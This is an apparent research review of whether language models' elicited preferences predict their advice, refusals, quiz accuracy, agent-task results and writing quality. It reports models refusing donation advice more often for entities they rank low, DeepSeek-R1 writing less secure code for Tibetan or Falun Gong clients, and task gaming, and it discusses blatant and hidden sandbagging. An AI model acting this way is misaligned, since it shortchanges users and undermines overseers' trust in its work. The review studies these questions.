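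The near-perfect player is easy to beat on some of the six measures because it gives almost no probability to any action except the best one. It therefore does very badly on measures that score probabilities whenever a model chooses anything else. It is fairer to compare how often each method predicts the action correctly. The games also have a lot in common, including the range of choices, the scripted partner and the description of each choice as a contribution to a community or effort on its resource. Ajzen and Fishbein's principle that measures should match the behavior suggests that choices in one such game should predict choices in another better than a one-off price list would.

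The models followed the personas' broad priorities well. Intended and estimated weights correlated at 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game, and 0.83 in the tests. In the games, personas with an intended altruism of 0 had an average estimate of 0.05, and those with an intended altruism of 1 had an average of 0.93. The models did not reproduce finer distinctions. Intended money weights of a third and a half produced almost the same estimates (0.47 and 0.48).

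How well a persona worked also depended on the game. The persona told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. A developer who tested it only in the first game would greatly overestimate its environmental weight in the third. Even so, instructed altruism carried over from the tests to the games much better than the models' default altruism did. That isn't surprising, because the persona's instructions are in the conversation each time, whereas a default preference has to come from training.

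The study covers three mid-sized models. It uses only one wording for each game and persona, so we don't know how much the estimates depend on phrasing. The partners follow scripted rules that are disclosed to the models. With an unknown partner, researchers would have to estimate what the model expects the partner to do, because a model that wrongly expects to be exploited could look selfish.

### Inferring costs from medical decisions

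Yamin and colleagues, whose method for inferring the weight given to medical errors appears in the first section, applied it to four diagnostic tasks covering structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying babies. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For comparison, they also asked each model how heavily to weigh a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferred decision, once in general and once for particular patients.

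They then combined each set of costs with the model's stated probabilities of illness and counted how often the resulting decision matched the model's actual one.

| Model | Stated costs, in general | Stated costs, per patient | Costs fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
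| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

The fitted costs describe the decisions better on average, but the comparison favors them. Yamin and colleagues appear to have fitted the costs to the same decisions they then tried to match, so the last column shows how well the costs describe those decisions more than how well they predict new ones. Matching is also easy when a model nearly always defers, as some did, because a fit that gives deferring almost no cost will match nearly every decision. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on the diabetes task, the fitted costs matched 98.6% of decisions and the stated costs matched none. Llama's fitted costs had almost no advantage overall. In four of the 16 combinations of model and illness, at least one version of the stated costs matched more decisions than the fitted costs did.

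The two sets of costs also come from different questions. When models stated their costs, deferring meant sending the patient for further testing. In the decision task, models were asked whether they could make a decision, and a "No" counted as deferring. A model that answers "No" may only be reporting that it is unsure, which doesn't imply that it assigns a low cost to further testing.

A stronger test is whether the fitted costs predict what happens when the prompt changes. Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use and predicted how much this would improve their decisions, measured by those costs and the true diagnoses. Predicted and actual improvements correlated at 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers replaced the instructed costs with costs fitted to the new decisions. This suggests the first prediction was imperfect mainly because the models only partly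 adopted the costs they were given. The 0.91 isn't a forecast, though, because it relies on costs fitted to the same decisions it is meant to predict.

The fitted costs failed a second test. The researchers gave the models the true probability that each patient was ill and predicted how much their decisions would improve if the costs stayed the same. The predicted and actual improvements correlated at −0.26. Adding the probability to the prompt had changed the costs as well as the beliefs, and the models now acted as if deferring had a higher cost. Their decisions also became more definite when the added line contained only their own estimate from another conversation, which told them nothing new about the patient. Noisy probability estimates probably don't explain the failure, because random errors that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10% changed the typical cost ratios by no more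 than 2.5%. So even costs inferred from a model's decisions may hold only for the prompt that produced them.

### Lotteries, surveys and risky advice

*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested whether economists' lotteries predict how risky a model's advice is. It compared the lotteries with two surveys, one of which asks how likely the respondent would be to do things such as take a skydiving class or move far away from family. The models then replied to two real-life dilemmas from each of 254 people, one of whom was considering a new career that would require paying for training. Another language model judged which replies were riskier. In a separate task, the models rated a bold reply against a cautious one.

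Of 54 models, 29 passed checks for competence and consistency. Among these, models that gave riskier survey answers also gave riskier advice and preferred riskier advice in others' replies. Their lottery choices predicted neither the advice they gave nor the advice they preferred. People's survey answers predicted which advice they preferred for their own dilemmas, but not how risky their advice to others was. Their lottery choices also predicted neither.

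This is a rare success for a questionnaire, and five models released later fell loosely along the same trend. But the effect is modest. A model that scored one point higher on the survey's seven-point scale was about 5 percentage points more likely to recommend the riskier option, and the data are compatible with anything from almost 0 to nearly 10 points. At the lowest reasoning setting, the link with written advice was too weak to distinguish from zero.

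The result also comes from comparing models with each other, and models from the same developer tend to be alike, so the 29 models provide less independent evidence than 29 unrelated models would. The Claude models, for instance, clustered at the risk-tolerant end of both the survey and the dilemmas. The survey may have predicted behavior better than the personality questionnaires in the previous section because it measures the one trait that the dilemmas are about.

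The failure of the lotteries is surprising because their prompt asked for advice, just as the dilemmas did, while the survey asked the models to imagine going skydiving. By the matching principle, this similarity in the requested action should have given the lotteries an advantage. A likely reason for their failure is that models often treated small lotteries as math problems. With a prize of $10, many models chose the option with the higher average payout, so their scores were nearly identical. Prizes of $1,000 or more revealed differences between models, but these still didn't predict advice. Most Claude models were fairly risk-tolerant in the survey and fairly cautious in the large lotteries.

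A lottery score can also change with the size of the prize and who receives it. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a Rethink Priorities study, measured each model's certainty equivalent, the sure payment it treats as equal to a gamble. The basic gamble gives a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. Because the sure payments rise in whole tokens, a model that only compares average payoffs scores 9.5, and a more cautious one scores lower. Kimi K3 scored 9.6 when the tokens were its own and 7.8 when it chose for a person. Claude Opus 5 went from 9.1 to 8.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 9.5.

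GPT-5.6 Sol also gave almost the same answer however the researchers worded or arranged this gamble. But when the stakes were in dollars, it became more cautious as the sums grew. It was risk-neutral when the average payout was $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average payout for certainty. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure rose from 10% to 24%. An investor who tested either model with small sums would overestimate how much risk it takes with large ones.

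Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models give such stable answers to simple gambles because they calculate the average payout, which doesn't depend on the wording. If so, we learn from this consistency that the models can do the arithmetic, but little about their attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, infer risk preferences from choices between financial assets with stated returns and volatility. They warn that these preferences may not describe behavior outside that setting. Mikaelson and colleagues leave to future research whether their risk profiles predict the conduct that worries safety researchers most, such as an agent cheating to get a higher score on its task.

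## Do preferences over causes predict advice, refusals and task results?

Economic tests measure general attitudes, such as how much a model values other people's earnings. Slama and colleagues measured something narrower, how a model ranks 72 specific entities, and tested whether it treats the entities near the top better than those near the bottom. They label the five models A to E without naming them. Models A and B come from one provider and C, D and E from another, so the five are less independent than models from five different companies would be.

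The February 2026 preprint gives the detailed figures. The study later appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, where its abstract describes the same pattern of results.

The table shows how each model's preference ranking correlated with its treatment of the entities in separate queries. A positive number always means that the model treated higher-ranked entities more favorably, for example by refusing less often.

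| Model | Donation advice | Dividing $100,000 | Refusing donation advice | Quiz accuracy | Refusing quiz questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.15 | never refused |
| B | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.55 | never refused |
| C | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

### Donation advice

In the first test, a user has won $1,000 in the lottery and asks which of two entities to donate it to. Each model answered this question five times for each of the 2,556 pairs, and the researchers calculated Elo scores from the answers as they had for the preference questions. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

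These correlations are higher than the 0.91 to 0.92 between the two ways of measuring preferences. A model's pairwise choices therefore seem to predict its donation advice better than they predict its direct ranking, although the direct ranking covered only 36 of the entities. This is probably because the donation question closely resembles the preference question, which asks for the name "I should choose" and so already sounds like a request for advice.

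In the second test, a user who has won $100,000 wants to divide it among 36 entities. The correlation between the preference scores and the amounts was 0.80 for Model B and 0.90 or 0.91 for the others. This prompt also leaves little room for the amounts to disagree with the scores, because the user asks for different amounts, with more going to "more useful" entities. The model is therefore asked to rank the entities by something close to their impact and can't split the money equally. The correlation depends only on the order of the amounts, so it doesn't show how strongly a model favors any entity. A model that gave every entity between $2,700 and $2,850 could have as high a correlation as one that gave half the money to its favorite.

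Still, a model's ranking of these entities nearly always predicts which one it will recommend, provided that it answers. The researchers again used prompts that discouraged refusal. In a separate test of refusals, Model D gave no valid answer after 100 attempts in 37% of cases, so its correlation of 0.98 partly reflects advice that ordinary users would struggle to get.

### Counting refusals

To measure refusals, the researchers repeated each donation question until the model named exactly one of the two entities, and counted the attempts. A model that refuses half the time needs two attempts on average, and one that refuses nine times out of ten needs ten. They stopped after 100 failures and recorded these cases as 101 attempts. Replies that mentioned both entities also counted as failures, so the count includes more than outright refusals.

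They then averaged the number of attempts for each entity over all the pairs it appeared in. All five models needed more attempts for entities they ranked lower, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. For four of the models, leaving out the cases that reached the limit didn't change the direction of the result. The researchers excluded the fifth, Model D, from this check because it had reached the limit so often.

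The refusal results are better evidence than the donation advice, even though the correlations are lower, because refusing to pick is a different behavior from picking one entity over another, which is what the preference questions measure. A model could easily rank one charity below another and still answer every question about both.

The size of the effect varied greatly between models. Slama and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the number of attempts from the preference scores of both entities. According to its coefficients, if both entities score one standard deviation below average, Model D needs about 43 more attempts than it does for two average entities, while Model A needs about 1.3 more. The separate effects of the two entities add up to less than this, about 35 attempts for Model D and 0.7 for Model A. That makes sense, because a model that dislikes only one of the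 options can recommend the other.

Preferences explained between 5% (Model A) and 31% (Model D) of the variation in attempts from one query to the next. The correlations in the table are higher because averaging over many queries for each entity removes most of the noise. Preferences therefore predict well which entities a model refuses to discuss more often, but they don't reliably predict whether it will refuse a particular user.

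The models rarely gave a reason that would let a user notice that they answered more readily about some entities than others. A language model sorted the failed replies by the reason given. In Model B, 92% of refusals appealed to neutrality. In Models C, D and E, between 63% and 77% told the user that the decision was personal. Model A's reasons were more varied, and it often gave none. For higher-ranked entities, a larger share of the refusals called the decision personal and a smaller share appealed to neutrality.

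These refusals may be due to controversy about some of the entities rather than to a preference. Developers train models to be careful with controversial subjects, so a model may refuse more often when one comes up. It may also rate controversial entities lower because it has read more criticism of them. The ranking would then predict refusals even if it had no influence on them. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish causes. A simple test of this explanation would be to ask people to rate how controversial each entity is, then compare only entities with similar ratings.

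### Quiz questions with a prize

The third test involves the entity only as the beneficiary of a donation, whereas advice and refusals concern the entity itself. A user says they are in an online competition and will donate the $1,000 prize to the entity if they win by getting the last question right. The question comes from BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. The model answered the same 9,427 questions for every entity, so differences in difficulty can't explain why it did better for some entities than for others.

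Models B and C were more accurate when the money would go to entities they ranked higher (ρ = 0.55 and 0.64). Model D tended to be less accurate for those entities (ρ = −0.24), and Models A and E showed no significant relationship. The researchers decided before the test that an effect in two models would be weak evidence that preferences carry over to performance, in three moderate and in four or more strong, so these results count as weak evidence.

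The differences in accuracy are also very small. Model C answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred, or about one extra correct answer in every 150 questions. The correlation can be 0.64 despite this small gap because it measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference. With thousands of questions per entity, a consistent rise of even a fraction of a point can be detected.

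The pattern doesn't seem specific to these questions. On a separate set of 3,270 questions, the correlations were 0.38 for Model B, 0.59 for Model C and −0.29 for Model D, while Models A and E again had no significant correlation. Model D's reversed result is harder to dismiss because it appeared in both sets; its p-value on the larger set (0.044) would not have been convincing alone. But both sets used the same 72 entities, so accuracy may still depend on something else about them, such as how distracting their names are.

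On the smaller set, the researchers also compared the results with accuracy when the prompt mentioned no entity. Models B and C did better when the prompt mentioned one, even when the prompt without one also stressed that the stakes were high. The researchers suggest that, for these two models, naming any beneficiary may matter more than which one is named.

The models' refusals on the quiz were just as mixed. The researchers removed the text that discouraged refusal and gave the models 500 of the questions, three times for each entity. Models A and B never refused. Model C refused more often when the money would go to entities it ranked lower (correlation 0.69), as it had with donation advice. Model D refused more often for entities it ranked higher (−0.54), although it had refused donation advice more often for those it ranked lower. Model E's correlation of 0.23 was not quite significant.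 Question difficulty explains little of this, because how often the models attempted a question was only weakly related to how hard the question was when no entity was named.

Some of the reasons models gave for refusing also depended on the beneficiary. For lower-ranked entities, Model C was more likely to say that answering would be cheating or that it did not support the entity, and less likely to call the question impossible. Objecting to cheating is reasonable when a user asks for help in a competition, but the objection applies equally when the money goes to a favored entity. Model E almost never objected to supporting an entity unless that entity was among the lowest-ranked. Model D's reasons didn't appear to depend on its preferences.

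Models C and D were less accurate for the entities that drew more refusals, which Model C ranked low and Model D ranked high. Perhaps a model inclined to refuse also answers slightly worse when the prompt pushes it to reply. If so, the small gap in accuracy would be a side effect of that inclination and wouldn't show that the model tries harder for entities it prefers. Two models are too few to establish this, and it can't explain Model B, which never refused but still did better for entities it ranked higher.

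### Longer tasks

The final test gave the models more opportunity to work hard or give up. Each model ran as an agent that could use a command line, write Python code and search the web. It attempted 53 tasks from the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 16 hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark. The user told the model that a competition's organizers would donate up to $1,000 to an entity, depending on how many tasks the user or the model solved.

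These runs are expensive, so the researchers used only each model's five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked entities, with five attempts at every task for each entity. That gives 1,325 GAIA runs and 400 Cybench runs for each group. They found no significant difference between the groups on either benchmark for any of the five models.

How much this result means depends on how large a difference the test could have detected. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results, includes a standard approximation for this kind of calculation. If about a share p of runs succeeds and each group has n independent runs, the smallest difference that a test will detect 80% of the time is

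2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the 80% chance of detection. At a success rate of 50%, the formula gives √(0.5/1,325) × 2.8 for GAIA, or 5.4 percentage points. The other figures in the table come from the same formula, and the last row uses Model C's 0.6-point gap on the quiz.

| | GAIA | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per group | 1,325 | 400 |
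| Difference detected 80% of the time | 5.4 points | 9.9 points |
| Difference detected half the time | 3.8 points | 6.9 points |
| Chance of detecting a 0.6-point difference | 6% | 5% |

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate reports a difference 5% of the time even when none exists, so these tests could hardly have distinguished a 0.6-point effect from no effect. Detecting that effect 80% of the time would have required about 109,000 runs per group.

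The test would still be weak under different assumptions. The researchers chose the Cybench exercises for their high solve rates, and success rates near 100% vary less. If the success rate were 90% on both benchmarks, the difference the test could detect 80% of the time would fall to 3.3 percentage points for GAIA and 5.9 for Cybench.

The calculation also does not account for both groups attempting the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing results task by task, so differences in difficulty cancel out. If the tasks ranged evenly from impossible to trivial, and the entity had the same effect on all of them, the thresholds would be about 4.4 and 8.1 points. However, if the entity affects some tasks much more than others, the true uncertainty is larger, because 25 attempts at one exercise provide less information than one attempt at each of 25 exercises.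 This could matter a lot for Cybench, since only 16 of its exercises were used.

When Slama and colleagues reanalyzed the quiz results for the same ten entities, preferences still had a significant effect only for Model C. Its coefficient of 0.02 corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.2 percentage points at the quiz's accuracy, or half a point on tasks that a model solves half the time. The effect was no longer significant for Model B, although these were the entities it ranked furthest apart. The analysis also found no significant difference between the effect of preferences on the quiz and on the agent tasks, so the study doesn't show that preferences matter less in longer tasks. They may appear to matter less only because the quiz had enough data to detect a tiny effect and the agent tasks didn't.

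The agent tasks do rule out large effects. If a model had solved 60% of the tasks for favored entities and 45% for disfavored ones, the test would almost certainly have detected the difference on both benchmarks. This is evidence against blatant sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. It is weaker evidence against hidden sandbagging, because a model trying to avoid detection might hold back only occasionally or only on tasks that matter to it. Slama and colleagues say they did not test for hidden goals or strategic behavior.

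### Why performance might not follow preference

Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the small effects on performance. The first is that developers train models so heavily to be helpful that the models try to do well whoever benefits, so preferences have little effect. The researchers speculate that more complex tasks could strengthen this pressure to be helpful. The second explanation is that the preferences are associations picked up from training data. A model may have learned to link one charity with good works and another with scandal, which is enough to produce a consistent ranking but may not make the model work harder for the first.

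The first explanation doesn't easily account for the refusals. All five models refused donation advice more often for entities they ranked lower, and refusing is about the least helpful thing a model can do, so training to be helpful evidently doesn't suppress every effect of a preference. However, developers also train models to refuse some requests. A model may therefore have learned that refusing is sometimes acceptable, without ever having been rewarded for a deliberately bad answer. This would explain why preferences have a larger effect on whether a model helps than on how well it helps.

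The second explanation fits the overall pattern more simply. An association with an entity should matter most when the answer is about that entity, as in donation advice, and least when the prompt only mentions it in passing. This explanation could also account for Model D, which was slightly less accurate for entities it ranked higher, if a familiar or emotive name distracts the model from the passage. If helpfulness were only suppressing a preference, the effect should shrink towards zero, not reverse.

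Which explanation is right matters for safety, because a suppressed preference could resurface in a model with less helpfulness training, or when it isn't clear what the user wants. A shallow association might never affect a model's work much, although Slama and colleagues warn that its influence could grow as models get larger. They propose testing models with different amounts of helpfulness training, and using tasks in which the helpful response is less obvious. If helpfulness training suppresses preferences, the link between preferences and performance should be stronger in models with less of it.

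The effect on the quiz may also be small because the prompt asked for a one-word answer with no explanation, to keep reasoning to a minimum. A model that answers immediately has almost no way to put in more effort, however strong its preference for the prize. Writing tasks leave much more room for effort, which is one reason to test preferences with essays and grant proposals, as Zhou and Ackerman did.

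## Does the promise of a preferred outcome make a model work better?

If elicited utilities motivated language models as desires motivate people, a model should write a better essay to save a thousand lives than to save one jellyfish. Zhou and Ackerman tested this prediction with four kinds of writing.

### The competition

They used seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro and two Qwen models. They fitted each model's utilities separately for four lists of 136 to 168 outcomes each, about religions, animals, countries and policies. In the first three lists, each outcome is a number of lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 Buddhists. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices and almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer.

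Each model then entered writing competitions. The researchers' forum post, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, reproduces a prompt in which the model has to argue in 250 to 400 words that cities should give up street parking to build bike lanes. According to the prompt, if the essay wins, a sponsor will pay for a project expected to save 60 giant pandas. The essay mustn't mention the sponsor, and the judges won't see that part of the prompt. The other tasks were to write an abstract for a grant proposal, write a report on a technical incident, and translate a Chinese passage into English.

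In each comparison, the model did the same writing task twice, once when promised an outcome from the top third of its own ranking of a list and once when promised one from the bottom third. Three small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged the two pieces in both orders without seeing the outcomes, and could declare a tie. There were 75 comparisons for each combination of model, task and list, or 8,400 in total.

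The judges declared a tie in more than half of the comparisons. In the other 3,865, the piece written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the higher-ranked outcome.

### What the interval leaves open

The overall result rules out all but a small average effect. At the top of the interval, the preferred outcome would win roughly 25 of every 100 comparisons, lose 21, and tie 54. Few users would notice such a difference. But these comparisons could easily miss an effect as small as the half-point gap in quiz accuracy that Slama and colleagues found.

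The result for individual models is less conclusive. Each combination of model and task had only about 138 comparisons without a tie, and Zhou and Ackerman used a strict threshold because they were testing 28 combinations at once. A model had to win about 64% of its comparisons on a task to meet that threshold, so a model with a noticeable bias that won 58% would probably have missed it.

If there is a small effect, it is most likely in the grant abstracts, where the preferred outcome won 53.8% of the time (49.5% to 58.3%). Abstracts written for preferred outcomes were also about five words longer than those for low-ranked outcomes. Both results may be due to chance, because the range for the win rate includes 50% and the length difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of text features the researchers examined.

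The researchers also didn't match the number of lives in each pair, so a typical comparison might set 1,000 people of one religion against one person of another. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether models work harder to save more lives, and only incidentally whether they work harder for favored groups. This arguably strengthens the null result, because if the difference between a thousand lives and one doesn't improve an essay, a difference in nationality alone probably won't either.

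### Checking that the writing could improve

A null result would mean little if the models couldn't write any better or the judges couldn't tell when they did. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three more comparisons on the same tasks. In one, both prompts promised to fund a healthcare project at a children's hospital, but one ended with a plea for maximum effort. In another, the prompt called the model either "world-class" or "skilled" at the task. The last compared a harmful cause, such as developing bioweapons to attack particular ethnic groups, with a competition that had no sponsor. The table shows how often the first-named version won, excluding ties, so 50% means no difference.

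| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Plea for effort or none | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful cause or none | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

The plea for effort passed the strict threshold in 25 of the 28 combinations. It made essays 17 words longer on average and incident reports 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer pieces. But length doesn't fully explain the result, because a separate model rated the essays' arguments as deeper and the translations' English as more natural even after the researchers adjusted for length. This suggests that the writing had room to improve and that the judges could detect the improvement.

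The plea isn't a perfect comparison for the promised outcomes, because it is an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. It also came at the end of the prompt, whereas the outcome came earlier and was followed by an order to focus only on the topic. The harmful causes are a better comparison, because they appeared in the same place as the other outcomes and, like them, changed only what winning would bring about. Models wrote worse for these causes even after the researchers removed all refusals, and removing them probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. The sentence about the sponsor can therefore affect the writing. The evidence is clearest for grant abstracts and translations, since the intervals for the other two tasks include 50%.

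### Utility size, reasoning and ceiling effects

Perhaps the preferences were too weak to affect performance. In that case, the advantage should grow with the gap in utility between the two outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable trend, but their estimate is imprecise. In their regression, the win rate rises by 0.7 percentage points per unit of utility, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.2. The gaps ranged from 0.31 to 4.23 units, so the win rate at the largest gap could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points lower to more than 12 points higher than at the smallest.

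They also compared outcomes of different utility with a competition that had no stated prize. Higher utility again brought no reliable improvement, and models wrote no better even when the prize was saving 1,000 people than when no prize was stated. A narrow range of utilities less easily explains this result, unless models respond only to even higher stakes.

The researchers ran the main experiment with reasoning turned off, so the models may not have had a chance to consider what was at stake. When they turned reasoning on for the essays, promising a preferred outcome still made no difference. They didn't repeat this for the other three tasks.

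The results could reflect a ceiling effect, in which the models already wrote as well as they could for every outcome. To check, the researchers compared writing for high-ranked outcomes with writing from the prompt that the plea for effort had easily beaten. Writing for the high-ranked outcomes won 48.6% of the time (45.7% to 51.4%), so the models could have written better but didn't. The comparison prompt also promised money for a children's hospital, so this test doesn't show what happens when nothing is at stake.

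Tests with a single correct answer are less informative. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the models solved 57.7% of problems when promised high-ranked outcomes, 59.5% when promised low-ranked ones and 57.3% with no prize. But according to the forum post, a strong plea for effort didn't raise scores on this benchmark either. If asking a model directly to try harder doesn't change its score, we can't use the benchmark to tell whether a promised outcome makes it try harder.

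### Promises of money

The same problem limits two larger studies of payment. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested the popular advice to offer chatbots a tip or threaten them. They gave five models 198 science questions and 100 engineering questions, 25 times each, under nine versions of the prompt. Offering $1,000 or a trillion dollars had no meaningful overall effect on accuracy, and neither did threatening to punch the model or kick a puppy. The researchers couldn't predict which individual questions a prompt would affect, but changing the prompt could raise or lower accuracy on a single question by up to about 35 percentage points, so someone who tries a tip on a few questions could easily conclude that it works.

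*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest available in early 2026. Average accuracy across the models was 68.6% when the prompt promised a bonus of $0.50 per correct answer and 68.1% when it ruled out any pay. Each figure comes from 3,680 attempts, so a true gain of more than about three points is unlikely.

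Belotti and colleagues attribute this to language models having "no effort margin", because the architecture fixes how much computation each query triggers. That can't be right in general, because the architecture fixes only the computation for each word, and a model can vary how many words it writes and how long it reasons before answering. Zhou and Ackerman's plea for effort made models write longer and better pieces. The explanation is more plausible for adding three numbers, especially since Belotti and colleagues had already set reasoning effort to "high" wherever they could adjust it.

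Neither study measured how much the models valued money. A model might rank money for itself very low. A promise of money should then have no effect, even if utilities do motivate models. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by taking each prize from the model's own ranking.

### Did the models believe the promise?

A commenter on the forum post suggested that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake, and a model that doubted the sponsor existed would have no reason to work harder for the pandas. According to the reply, however, the harmful causes did change the writing, even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt. The reply also cited the judgments of two other language models, which read the reasoning that models produced before answering and found that it took the promise at face value much more often than it expressed suspicion.

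The second point is stronger, although a model could have doubts without writing them down. The results for harmful causes don't show that the models believed what they were told, because training to avoid bioweapons could make a model hold back even when the scenario is obviously fictional. Researchers could run a stronger test by actually donating according to the results and giving the model a way to verify this, though that would be expensive over thousands of essays.

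Doubt about the promise is likely to be a bigger problem with stronger models, which may recognize an artificial prompt more easily. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of cost, and nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on them since. Belotti and colleagues' results suggest that the strongest models of early 2026 didn't respond to promised money either, but the study tested only tasks that leave little room for effort.

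### Trained to do well whatever the prize

Another commenter asked whether training had already optimized the models for quality, so that their preferences no longer made a difference. The reply was that the plea for effort still improved the writing, so the models could do better. That answers only part of the objection, because training may teach a model to work to a similar standard on every request, whoever benefits, and to exceed it only when the user asks. Like the models tested, such a model would write better when asked to try harder but not when promised that doing so would save pandas, and it could still have a real preference for saving them.

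Slama and colleagues raised the same possibility for their quiz and proposed testing models with less of this training. As far as the forum post's author knows, all experiments on pairwise utilities have used models trained as assistants.

Zhou and Ackerman also didn't give the same tasks to human writers, so we don't know how often people would write a better essay to save a thousand lives than to save one. A professional writer might produce much the same essay in both cases and still care about the difference.

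### Do only bad outcomes matter?

In three of the four lists, even the lowest-ranked outcomes were good. For religions, every model ranked saving one person lowest, and for animals the lowest-ranked outcomes were mostly saving a cockroach, a jellyfish or a tarantula. No model has a reason to sabotage its work to prevent these. The list of policies, however, included some that the models consistently ranked low, such as a national ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty.

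The only sign of an effect in the main experiment involves these policies. When Zhou and Ackerman sorted the comparisons into ten groups by the size of the utility gap, the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time in the group with the largest gaps. The forum post attributes this entirely to policies. Compared with when the prompt named no outcome, the models seem to have written worse for policies they disliked and no better for policies they liked. The group had about 390 comparisons, and its result is only just significant after correcting for the ten groups tested. None of the four lists showed a significant trend on its own. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the results for harmful causes.

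Developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so the models' strongest preferences may well be about what to avoid. According to *do llms have stable preferences*, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4's strongest preference was against harmful tasks, while its other preferences were weak or absent. A utility scale fitted mainly to pleasant outcomes could miss the only part of the range that affects effort. To test this, researchers could rank harmful causes alongside pandas and policies, then check whether the quality of a model's work falls as utility falls. Zhou and Ackerman chose their harmful causes without measuring any model's utility for them.

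Work for disfavored groups can also get worse when the prompt doesn't mention a prize. The security company CrowdStrike had DeepSeek-R1 write code for various clients (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). With no client named, 19% of its programs had security flaws. For an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. The Tibetan figure comes from only about 250 replies to one of 121 versions of the prompt, so the true increase could be much smaller. But CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong.

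CrowdStrike didn't measure the model's preferences, so we can't tell whether a ranking would have predicted these flaws. The company suspects that DeepSeek's training taught the model to associate the names with something bad, and that this association affected its code. If so, the model needn't be trying to harm anyone, though the flaws would affect a Tibetan client in the same way.

### What counts as an incentive

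Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences they measured "affirmatively do not serve as behavioral incentives". *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) defines incentives in a way that excludes promises made in a prompt. An incentive must be something that the agent's owner can set and the agent can observe, and it must depend on verified results and change what the agent can do or gain. Thinking time and access to tools qualify. In a small experiment with two models and 60 tasks, Su found that motivating language had no detectable effect (p = 0.62), while a policy for allocating computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%.

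This definition doesn't settle the dispute. More computing power can improve a model's work whether or not the model wants anything. If a model did value pandas, saving them would benefit it, so we can't apply Su's last condition without already knowing the answer to Zhou and Ackerman's question.

Some promises in a prompt do change behavior. The forum post *separating cheating and aversion in task gaming* describes a coding task with 258 errors. The model started a genuine repair in 1 of 100 runs when told that only a complete repair would earn credit, and in 41 of 100 when told that it would get credit for each part. It received no credit in either case. The promise of partial credit also implies that an incomplete repair is useful, so it may work more as an instruction than as a reward. A prize for pandas contains no such information about how to do the task.

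*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite of Zhou and Ackerman's result. Five older models, including GPT-4o, rated their motivation to do various tasks, and the ratings correlated at 0.33 to 0.41 with the quality of their work. When a commenter raised this study, the forum post's author replied that Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the outcome, whereas a model's rating of a task may just be a prediction of how well the model will do. The distinction is fair, since the tasks included counting from one to a billion, which no model is likely to rate highly or do well.

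Nahum and colleagues also tried to change the models' motivation, with results closer to Zhou and Ackerman's. Promising $1,000 raised the models' reported motivation but didn't reliably improve their work. Framing the work as futile or meaningless lowered performance in every model, though one of these prompts included the phrase "no point in trying hard", which is nearly an instruction not to try. The main exception was a threat to take money away, which raised performance more than the promise did in four of the five models.

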